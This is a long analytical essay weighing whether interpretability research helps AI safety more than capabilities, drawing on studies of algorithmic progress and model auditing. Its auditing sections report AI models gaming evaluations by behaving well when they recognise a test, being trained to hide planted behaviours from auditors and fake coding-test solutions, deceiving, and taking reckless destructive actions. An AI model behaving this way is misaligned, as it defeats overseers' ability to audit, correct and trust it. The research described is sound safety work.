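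Potts also lists the discovery of register tokens, which improved transformers for images, and cites studies of attention sinks and outlier values as a source of "numerous fundamental improvements". An attention sink is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little relevant information. Each attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. Discarding the oldest tokens to save memory used to ruin a model's output, but in 2023 the StreamingLLM project showed that keeping the first few tokens prevents this. In gpt-oss, the open models that OpenAI released in August 2025, every attention head has a learned setting that lets it attend to nothing, which OpenAI likens to attention sinks in its documentation.

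Outlier values, which are activations many times larger than the rest, make it harder to compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely. A scale wide enough for the outliers leaves little precision for the other values. An engineer who knows where the outliers are can store them separately. This makes the model cheaper to run, so it can do more work on the same budget, but it doesn't make the model smarter.

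Potts argues that every major innovation in AI comes from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and he counts such analysis as interpretability work even when it's ad hoc and relies on intuition. His example is positional encodings, which give a transformer each token's position in a text. Researchers studied why the early schemes failed on long texts and found better ones, which helped make today's long contexts possible. Potts uses this argument to answer the bitter lesson, Richard Sutton's claim that general methods using more computation beat methods built on human insight.

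Under such a broad definition, interpretability has clearly made AI more capable, but a safety funder can learn very little from that. Engineers would have studied attention sinks whether or not anyone worried about dangerous AI, because long conversations were breaking their products. If interpretability means examining internal computations, the work on attention sinks and Zeiler and Fergus's classifier still counts, but the error analysis in *Zoology* doesn't. If we count only capability gains that came from safety research, most of Potts's examples are excluded, and the main one remaining is the research on induction heads.

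Supporters are inconsistent if they define interpretability broadly to argue that it's useful but narrowly to argue that it's harmless, as are critics who define it narrowly to argue that it's useless but broadly to argue that it's harmful. The history of positional encodings shows that understanding networks can improve them, but it's poor evidence about the effects of funding more research on sparse autoencoders.

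More recent work uses formal interpretability tools to improve models directly, which makes the effect on capabilities easier to test. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes a robotics result in which researchers removed harmful demonstrations from the training data, and Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* uses a model's internal features as a training signal. These researchers apply the tool to the model they are improving, whereas H3's designers only read about a mechanism in a different kind of network. This is stronger evidence that interpretability caused the improvement, but to show that it was necessary, the researchers would also have to beat a simpler method given the same data and computation.

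### Can a nearly empty record reassure anyone?

In forum debates in 2023, a defender of interpretability research challenged critics to name a substantial state-of-the-art advance that it had decisively influenced. He could think of none, and concluded that interpretability research reliably helps safety with almost no effect on capabilities. Zeiler and Fergus's classifier seems to be a counterexample, though it was already a decade old and didn't come from safety research. Someone suggested that Hyena would be another if it performed as its designers promised, but so far it hasn't displaced attention in general-purpose language models.

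One critic argued that successful interpretability tools would also be debugging tools, which speed up progress wherever engineers have them. Another replied that interpretability had so far done as little for alignment as for capabilities, which fits Hobbhahn and Chan's suspicion that the tools are still too weak to help with either. The second critic added that attempts to use interpretability for capabilities already outnumbered attempts to use it for alignment. Another participant called this comparison unfair because researchers aiming for a complete understanding of models weren't yet trying to solve specific alignment problems.

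Interpretability may have added little to capabilities so far only because its tools are still weak. That possibility doesn't show that interpretability will become dangerous, but it limits what we can conclude from the record. Potts's view also weakens the case that interpretability favours safety, because he thinks it has led to many improvements in models but can't point to a success story in safety.

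Most new architectures fail, whatever inspired them, so a short run of failures would be likely even if interpretability were a fairly good source of ideas. Suppose researchers had tried ten designs inspired by interpretability and none had lasted. If each had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Such a record would rule out regular breakthroughs, but not one every five or ten attempts. Even a much lower rate would matter if a single success could substantially cut the cost of training leading models, as Hobbhahn and Chan thought a solution to superposition might.

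## How much has interpretability helped safety so far?

A small effect on capabilities counts in interpretability's favour only if the research has helped safety more. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, argued that it had done very little for safety. He went through the reasons people gave for doing interpretability research and argued that, for most of them, people could probably reach the goal more easily without it.

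Induction heads were one of his examples. Supporters cited them as a sign that interpretability could help forecast sudden jumps in ability. But researchers noticed the jump by measuring a model's errors during training and checking whether it could copy random sequences. Looking inside the model only showed them that induction heads appeared at the same time.

Charbel-Raphaël considered detecting deception out of reach. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, and only the highest two would help against a deceptive model. Charbel-Raphaël put the field at level two. He also quoted Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when inspected. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

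Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed in the comments. He thought nobody can list the uses of a breakthrough in advance, just as nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, also saw the research as a bet on abilities that later safety techniques could use. But he wanted researchers to try their tools on practical tasks along the way, because people who misunderstand a model will fail at those tasks.

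Around the start of 2025, Charbel-Raphaël went back over his claims and graded how likely each was to be right.

| Claim from 2023 | His later confidence in it |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is a poor predictor of future systems | Over 90% |
| It can give people a false sense of control | 70–90% |
| Most goals are easier to reach without it | 30–70% |
| Auditing for deception with it is out of reach | 30–70% |
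| Success at using it for safety could also help capabilities | 10–30% |

He had become less worried about capabilities and more hopeful about the methods. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and so had simple probes for catching "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. But he couldn't name one mechanistic technique that beat older methods at a practical goal on a realistic model. The first major demonstrations of deception had come from testing models' behaviour.

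### Audits of models with planted faults

Whether he was right depends on what auditors can find with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also use its internals.

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the planted fault was a hidden objective to exploit errors in the system that scored the model's answers. Three of the four teams found it, but Sam Marks, the lead author, later concluded that people should lower their estimate of how much they need interpretability. He wrote that semantic search had turned out to be a good baseline, and that understanding training data without interpretability was easier than he had realised. Semantic search looks through the training data for passages with a given meaning, so it requires access to the data but not to the model's internals.

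A single game with a few human teams can't show which tools matter. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers taught some models the behaviour through example conversations and others through documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

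With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It removed the chat formatting and had the model continue raw text from a wide variety of openings supplied by a second AI. The next two best tools were also black-box and used a second AI to write prompts.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing. With the tougher training, which penalised confessions directly, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. One tool, steering the model towards honesty, hurt results in every setting. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

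Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. Without them, the agent detected a model's hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 when it used features about AI governance to guide its questions, but in 15 with either of two black-box tools. In another case, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which were closely related to the model's hidden behaviour of faking solutions to coding tests. The agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

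The agent partly caused that failure, so a more capable investigator might get more from the same tools. The black-box methods also failed on the hardest models. On those that had learned from conversations and received the tougher training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a fault planted by narrow training may be easier to detect in a model's internals than one that arises naturally, so the white-box results could overstate how well these methods work on natural faults.

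### When models don't explain themselves

Interpretability should be most useful when a model's own account of itself is missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 copies of a small model, trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts, such as whether logging is on and how risky the request is, then decides whether to violate a safety policy. The rule uses between one and four of those facts. Some copies learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

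An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Let A be the best accuracy anyone could reach from those decisions and the model's explanation, and A′ the best accuracy after adding a white-box reading W. Zhong and Muhamed's team proved that

0 ≤ A′ − A ≤ √(½ I)

where I is the information that W provides about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already has. If I is zero, the reading can't improve the prediction, however accurately it describes the model's internals.

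| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations of its decisions were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they weren't, relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input pushed the model towards its decision, added about four or five points. With only three example decisions instead of ten, it added about ten points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, on which researchers have spent much more effort, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that most of the tools detected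 which facts were in the input, and that relevance patching detected which of them affected the decision.

Relevance patching may have an advantage partly because it compensates for an auditor that reasons poorly from examples. The team also tried a simple program that took a majority vote among many possible rules consistent with the ten decisions. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 78.5% when the explanations were false, almost the same as relevance patching. However, the program was given the form of the rule in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

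A later experiment also suggests that black-box audits depend on how much a model reveals. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for planted biases in models that write out their reasoning. The more often a model mentioned its bias in that reasoning, the more often the agent found it by black-box methods, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box tools may therefore be performing better than white-box tools partly because today's models reveal so much. If later models reveal less, white-box tools will matter more, but Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that the most studied ones aren't ready to replace black-box tools.

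### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

Most auditing experiments test a whole investigation, so it can be hard to tell whether the tool or the investigator failed. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on the narrower task of detecting harmful user requests.

The team recorded activations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as it read harmful and harmless requests. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. They also made some harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous instruction contained. One kind of detector was an ordinary linear probe, which could use all the activations. The other could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder.

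The team expected a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts to do better on unfamiliar requests than a probe with access to everything, which might rely more on accidental patterns in the training examples. They tested both on new datasets with jailbreaks that neither had been trained on.

The linear probe scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means that it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Detectors using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data well. Detectors using about 20 features could, but they were distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

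The autoencoders were useful in one way, revealing that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues corrected this before training the probes, so the probes benefited from the autoencoders they outperformed. The team thought they could plausibly have found the problem by other means.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a broader comparison over many datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes beat ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the researchers were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

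A linear probe reads activations, so it is an interpretability method by the definition used here, and its success counts for the field. Marks disagrees, saying that using a probe only as a classifier, without studying what it has found, isn't interpretability in the relevant sense. Under either definition, DeepMind's experiment doesn't show that detecting harmful requests requires internal access, because another AI model could read the requests themselves. The probe's clearest advantage is that it takes little extra computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway. A company can therefore run it on every request, which is a real safety benefit even if it involves very little understanding.

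Marks also thought the test was a poor one for sparse autoencoders, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not help a detector generalise. He puts more hope in cases where people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no data that isolates it. He and his colleagues used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's occupations from their biographies, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but still believes harder versions will need interpretability.

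### Findings that changed a safety assessment

AI companies publish reports, called system cards, on how new models performed in safety tests. A model may behave well in these tests only because it detects that it is being tested, and Anthropic has used interpretability in its system cards to check for this.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero. But the model told its testers that it suspected a test, or refused to go on, about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic found that the model's internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that when the company suppressed the representations of being tested and reran the scenarios, the model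 misbehaved roughly 8% of the time.

This is the best evidence so far that access to a model's internals can change a safety verdict. The model often wrote that it was being tested, so a black-box method had already shown that it recognised tests. But reading its answers couldn't show how it would have behaved if it hadn't recognised them. Testers could have tried making the scenarios more realistic, but this gets harder as models get better at spotting tests, and testers can't rely on a model's answers to show when it has still recognised one. The 8% is also an imperfect measurement, because altering activations can produce behaviour that the model would never show by itself, like the false confessions from Sheshadri's honesty steering.

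Anthropic has kept using the technique, and the results haven't always been reassuring. In April 2026, suppressing the same kind of representation in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour by more than it had in earlier models, a worrying sign about the company's tests. The technology site All Things How reports that Anthropic released the model without having fully resolved the finding. How much such a finding reduces risk depends on how the company responds to it.

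Other findings have added less. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Behavioural tests had found these actions, and interpretability analyses indicated that the model is aware they are transgressive while taking them. This suggests that the fault isn't simple ignorance of the rules, and knowing that could help engineers choose a remedy. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

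Anthropic chooses which of these findings about its own products to report, and outsiders can't repeat most of the experiments because they lack access to the models' internals. The controlled comparisons are easier to check and less favourable to interpretability.

### Small benefits and small costs

The benefits so far come mostly from probes that take little compute, steering during tests, and estimates of which inputs drove a decision. None of these requires anything like a complete account of how a model works. Marks thinks we should expect this, because if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

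Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, took almost the opposite view of mechanistic interpretability in his reply to Charbel-Raphaël. He thought it would probably have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all. Researchers would need to be able to explain about 90% of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. He estimated that a full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 100 million words. Existing explanations fell far short of that 90% standard, even though researchers had chosen the easiest parts to explain. Greenblatt thought simpler, high-level methods could help without such complete success.

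If Greenblatt is right, mechanistic interpretability will do little for safety until it reaches the kind of understanding that Bushnaq and Soares expect to boost capabilities. Researchers can get useful safety benefits long before then if Marks is right. The results from probes and steering fit both views, because these are largely the methods that Greenblatt exempted from his claim. Marks's view would have gained support if sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing had clearly beaten a strong black-box baseline in the controlled tests, but neither has.

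Even if interpretability never helps capabilities, a small safety benefit may not justify the effort. Suppose a team's interpretability work would bring reliable safety tools forward by one month and powerful AI by one week. The gap between them would shrink by about three weeks, so the work would advance safety more than capabilities. But if the same people could shrink the gap by three months by developing better behavioural tests, choosing interpretability would leave it more than two months wider. Charbel-Raphaël thinks something like this has happened, and that evaluations and company safety policies have reduced risk more than interpretability has. Someone replying to Marks conceded that black-box methods can answer many questions about today's models, but argued for continuing to invest in interpretability because those methods may not be enough for future models.

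## Do capability gains come from scale and not from understanding?

Interpretability has added so little to capabilities possibly because understanding was never what made AI better. People who think so usually cite Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use a lot of computation work best in the end, by a large margin.

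Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. With a fixed amount of computing power, researchers can do little to improve a system except build in what people know about the task. He thinks this always helps at first. But a few years later far more computing power is available, and the built-in knowledge tends to complicate the system in ways that stop it from using that power well.

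The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Frederick Jelinek, who worked on speech recognition, joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist (quoted in Rogers, 2026).

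### How the lesson became a reply to worries about spillover

Both critics and defenders of interpretability have used Sutton's argument, though he wasn't writing about the field. Critics take it to mean that interpretability won't lead to lasting improvements in AI, an objection Potts set out to answer. Defenders find the same prediction reassuring, because they think research that can't produce lasting improvements in AI can't make it much more dangerous.

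Lawrence Chan offered reassurance in 2023, when people were worried about H3. He pointed out that earlier researchers had also credited interpretability for advances in capabilities, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had ended up in state-of-the-art models. He thought the bitter lesson applied to almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks.

Another participant thought attention was an obvious exception and asked what the others were. The reply listed residual connections, improved positional encodings and layer normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which helps preserve information across many layers. Layer normalisation rescales activations to keep them within a steady range.

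These exceptions weaken Sutton's argument less than they seem to. Residual connections and layer normalisation contain no knowledge about language, and they help developers use more computation by making large networks easier to train. Sutton also accepts that modern vision systems keep some built-in structure, such as convolution. He objects mainly to building in what people have discovered about the world, and wants researchers to build in only methods that let a system make its own discoveries.

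But that leaves a gap in the argument that interpretability is harmless. The chess researchers who lost knew about chess, whereas interpretability researchers are learning about networks. Somebody could use that knowledge to design a better general learning method, the kind of method Sutton recommends. His examples don't show that such knowledge is useless, since the people who won also had to understand search and learning.

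It isn't clear that language models are a good example of the lesson. In a 2025 podcast that Rogers quotes, Sutton called this an interesting question because language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

Supporters of interpretability should also be careful about relying on Sutton, who calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. He is warning against building such simplifications into AI, but if the contents of trained networks are that complex too, complete explanations of them will be very hard to obtain, and so will any safety benefits that depend on them.

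### Splitting progress into compute and algorithms

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress in language models came from computation. They usually define algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training) a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If the required compute halves, efficiency has doubled.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate comes from a formula fitted to data on about 230 models. In the formula, a model's error falls as its parameters and training data increase, and each passing year has the same effect as an increase in both.

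Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, that rate makes algorithms about 22,000 times as efficient. The compute that developers actually used grew about a million-fold. These factors multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms:

ln(22,000) / [ln(22,000) + ln(1,000,000)] ≈ 0.42

On this measure, 42% of the growth came from algorithms and 58% from compute. The team also compared particular pairs of models. For each pair, they added the factors in different orders and averaged how much each one reduced the error. By that method, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement.

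Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, produced a faster estimate in December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe but differ in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

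That figure is very uncertain, mostly because k is uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20. The full range is 1 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a historical range of 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

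Agreement among such estimates can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates with similar halving times, of six to eight months, describe completely different things. One of them concerns the cost of running models, which fell largely because developers trained small models to imitate larger ones. In estimates based on historical data, it is also hard to separate the effect of good algorithms from the effect of good companies. The 2024 analysis assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist, objected that this is false and that the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower.

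### Do algorithms themselves depend on scale?

Both of Ho's estimates assume that an improved algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small networks with and without certain improvements. Most changes, including better normalisation and positional encodings, cut compute by less than half. So two of the exceptions to the bitter lesson gave only modest savings, though Gundlach and colleagues note that some forms of normalisation also make training more stable, a benefit not counted in these savings.

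By contrast, the gain from switching to transformers grew with scale. In the experiments, an LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the trend to the amount of compute used in 2023 gives a factor of 352.

Another gain that depended on scale came from the Chinchilla project, which found in 2022 that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, this gain and the transformer together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. All the other improvements combined raised efficiency by a factor of only about 2.6.

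This supports Sutton's emphasis on computation, because both ideas would have helped much less if developers had kept training small models. It also suggests that a single good idea about structure can matter a lot. But neither idea came from interpretability. The Chinchilla researchers learned something important about networks by measuring the errors of many training runs, without reverse-engineering anything.

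But the largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions depend on extending trends across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers may also have favoured ideas that suit large models because they expected computing power to grow. With less of it, they might have looked for different ideas and found them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, but we can't infer from this how much progress there would have been without that growth.

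Much of what these estimates call algorithmic progress may be better data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models on every combination of seven model recipes and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a log scale, the recipes supplied about a third of the total gain.

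Patel and Han think research on models still mattered, mainly because it made larger training runs possible by preventing the failures that occur as models and computer clusters grow. An experiment that gives every recipe the same small amount of compute can't detect that benefit.

### An illustrative calculation

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much interpretability could be speeding up AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, and that interpretability inspired a proportion p of that growth. In days of progress, its yearly contribution is then

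365 × p × ln g / (ln g + ln 5)

Nobody has measured p, so the 1% and 10% in this table are only illustrations.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Algorithms' share of all growth | Days added per year if p is 1% | Days added per year if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 41% | 1.5 | 15 |
| 6× | 53% | 1.9 | 19 |
| 10× | 59% | 2.1 | 21 |

The choice of p matters much more than the disputed rate of algorithmic progress, g. Raising g from 3 to 10 increases the result by less than 50%, while raising p from 1% to 10% multiplies it by ten. To pass the relative test, a year of interpretability research needs to bring reliable safety tools forward by only about two days if p is 1%, or by two or three weeks if p is 10%.

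For any given p, these figures are upper bounds on the counterfactual effect in an ordinary year, because they include all the gains from ideas that interpretability inspired. If engineers would have found half of those gains that year anyway, the true contribution is half as large. The figures would also be smaller if interpretability only helped with model recipes, and if those made up a third of algorithmic progress, as in Patel and Han's experiment. Then 1% would come to roughly half a day a year. But interpretability can also help developers choose data, so it may be wrong to exclude the other two-thirds.

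In a comment on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, 1a3orn imagined that interpretability tools might put capabilities six months ahead after five years, which is about a tenth of all progress over the period. By the same calculation, if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold to sixfold a year, interpretability would have to inspire roughly a fifth to a quarter of all algorithmic progress to produce that lead. That is far more than it is known to have inspired so far.

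The calculation's main weakness is that it spreads the gains evenly over time. Gundlach's results suggest that one or two very large improvements produced most of the progress in algorithms. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to sixfold, the tenfold saving that Hobbhahn and Chan hoped for from superposition would equal eight to ten months of progress. Even a 1% chance of such a breakthrough each year would add more, on average, than the steady contribution in the 1% column.

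An improvement as large as the transformer's, estimated at a factor of 352, would equal about two years of progress. The bitter lesson suggests that interpretability is unlikely to produce steady gains, but it is much weaker evidence against a rare, large one.

### When understanding could matter more

The share of progress that comes from understanding may also rise as experiments get more expensive. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold a year. The compute used in each run grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. If these trends continue, each full-size experiment will take a growing share of the available computing power, so researchers will be able to try fewer ideas at that size.

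Small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones if the best ideas only work at scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good in small models but not in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out the opposite danger, that a change might look useless or even harmful in a small model but be valuable in a large one. Someone who understood why a change worked might be able to predict whether it would help a large model, which would prevent a lot of failed training runs. Interpretability researchers might provide that understanding, though H3 and Hyena show how easily success on small tests can mislead.

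Sutton's reasoning supports this worry. He says that if computing power stayed constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. His lesson therefore depends on a continuing supply of cheap computation, which Cunningham and colleagues expect could be slowed by shortages of power or capital. Understanding would then matter more relative to scale. But if Gundlach's results hold for large models, algorithms would also improve more slowly, so interpretability could contribute a larger share of capability gains while the total gains shrink.

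Automation might instead make trial and error easier. Patel and Han relay Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the sort that automated researchers could find just by testing. AI systems that run thousands of small experiments on data would reduce the need for human insight, at least where small experiments are informative.

The bitter lesson is also a weak argument against methods that use understanding to get more out of each unit of compute. Sutton says that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", although he thinks they usually do in practice, partly because they compete for researchers' time. Goodfire claims its approach is consistent with the lesson because it uses understanding to guide training without hard-wiring human ideas into the model.

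Whether such an insight keeps its value depends on how it changes the relationship between compute and capability. In the formula C = k ln F + b, an insight that halves the compute needed at every scale raises b. The proportional saving stays the same as models get larger. An insight that raises k becomes more valuable as compute increases, as the transformer apparently did. Hand-built knowledge of the kind Sutton criticises might raise b but lower k, making it useful in small models but harmful in large ones. Researchers who have tested an idea only in small models often can't tell whether it changes k or b, so they may have to decide whether to publish it before they know how much it could help capabilities.

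## What changes when interpretability tools are used in training?

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use an understanding of models to improve training. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, proposes that developers see what a model is about to learn from each example and decide whether it should, rather than rely on trial and error. This is more modest than Olah's deliberate design, because training would still build the network and people would control only what it learned.

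### Learning maths without the pirate

McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at maths but also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time. Intentional design would separate the two lessons in three steps.

The first step is to break down what the text would teach. For each token, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how changes to the model's activations would change its error. Goodfire compares this gradient with the features of a sparse autoencoder and gives each feature i a score

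sᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ fᵢ(t) ⟨dᵢ, g(t)⟩

where T is the number of tokens, fᵢ(t) is how active the feature is at token t, and the angle brackets measure how strongly the feature's direction dᵢ lines up with the gradient g(t). Features with large scores are the ones most involved in what the model would learn.

In the second step, software labels those features. Some in this example represent pirate speech, but the text would also strengthen features that nobody meant to teach, such as those for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

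The third step is to keep only the wanted changes to the model. If a user asks the model to stop talking like a pirate, the system finds the features with matching labels and blocks those changes, while still letting the model learn the maths. Simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the model learns the style anyway. McGrath says other algorithms work, though so far only for relatively simple behaviours. He imagines a language model with a written constitution eventually reviewing every example and deciding what the model in training should learn from it.

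He concedes that ordinary methods could solve the pirate problem, for example by generating maths solutions in plain English. But he claims intentional design has the advantage of needing no extra data and working on one example at a time.

McGrath also expects models to learn from fewer examples. A score or a preference between two answers carries very little information, whereas an expert can explain in a sentence what was wrong. Conventional training discards most of that explanation. If labels connect words to parts of the network, the system can use the explanation to correct the parts responsible. McGrath doesn't measure how many fewer examples this would take. But if the reduction is real, it would apply to useful skills as much as to bad habits, so the method that removes pirate speech could also teach a model maths from fewer examples.

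His answer to the bitter lesson is that Goodfire is adding computation to backpropagation, the general procedure that calculates gradients, and he expects dramatically better returns from scaling as a result. In the formula C = k ln F + b, he is predicting a rise in k, which becomes more valuable as compute grows. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, thinks Goodfire's methods could be a breakthrough, but she says their practical use will depend partly on whether the improvements justify the human effort of identifying and interpreting a model's internal patterns (Booth, 2026, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*). If that effort stays large, intentional design will run into the problem that Sutton described.

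### A probe that supplies the reward

Goodfire's first demonstration, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. It was simpler than the pirate example and didn't involve splitting gradients into parts. Reinforcement learning works well for maths and code because a program can easily check the answer. But checking a historical claim takes a person or a second AI model with web search, and a training run needs a huge number of checks.

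The team therefore ran the expensive checks once and trained probes to imitate them. They had Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, answer questions that call for many facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, then marked each claim as supported or false. One probe learned to find claims in Gemma's activations, and another to predict which of them Gemini would mark as false.

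When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to decide whether to keep it, retract it or correct it, and then write a suitable response. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections. During training, these two read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which stays the same while the model in training changes. The reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

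so a response earns little if it does badly on any of the three. The original Gemma judges the first two by reading the text.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. But only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made later claims more accurate, and the other 13 came from these repairs themselves. The 58% reduction also requires the model to write 32 candidate repairs each time, so that the probes can help choose the best. The untrained model hallucinated about 31% less when it used the same monitoring and inserted its own repairs, so roughly half of the reduction didn't require training on the probes' rewards.

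The cost savings are more impressive. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with the probes cost about $3,818, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The probes were also better than Gemma itself at identifying good repairs. When the original Gemma wrote 256 candidate repairs for each hallucination, choosing among them with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than having Gemma score them from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations apparently contained information about which repairs were good that it couldn't express in its scores.

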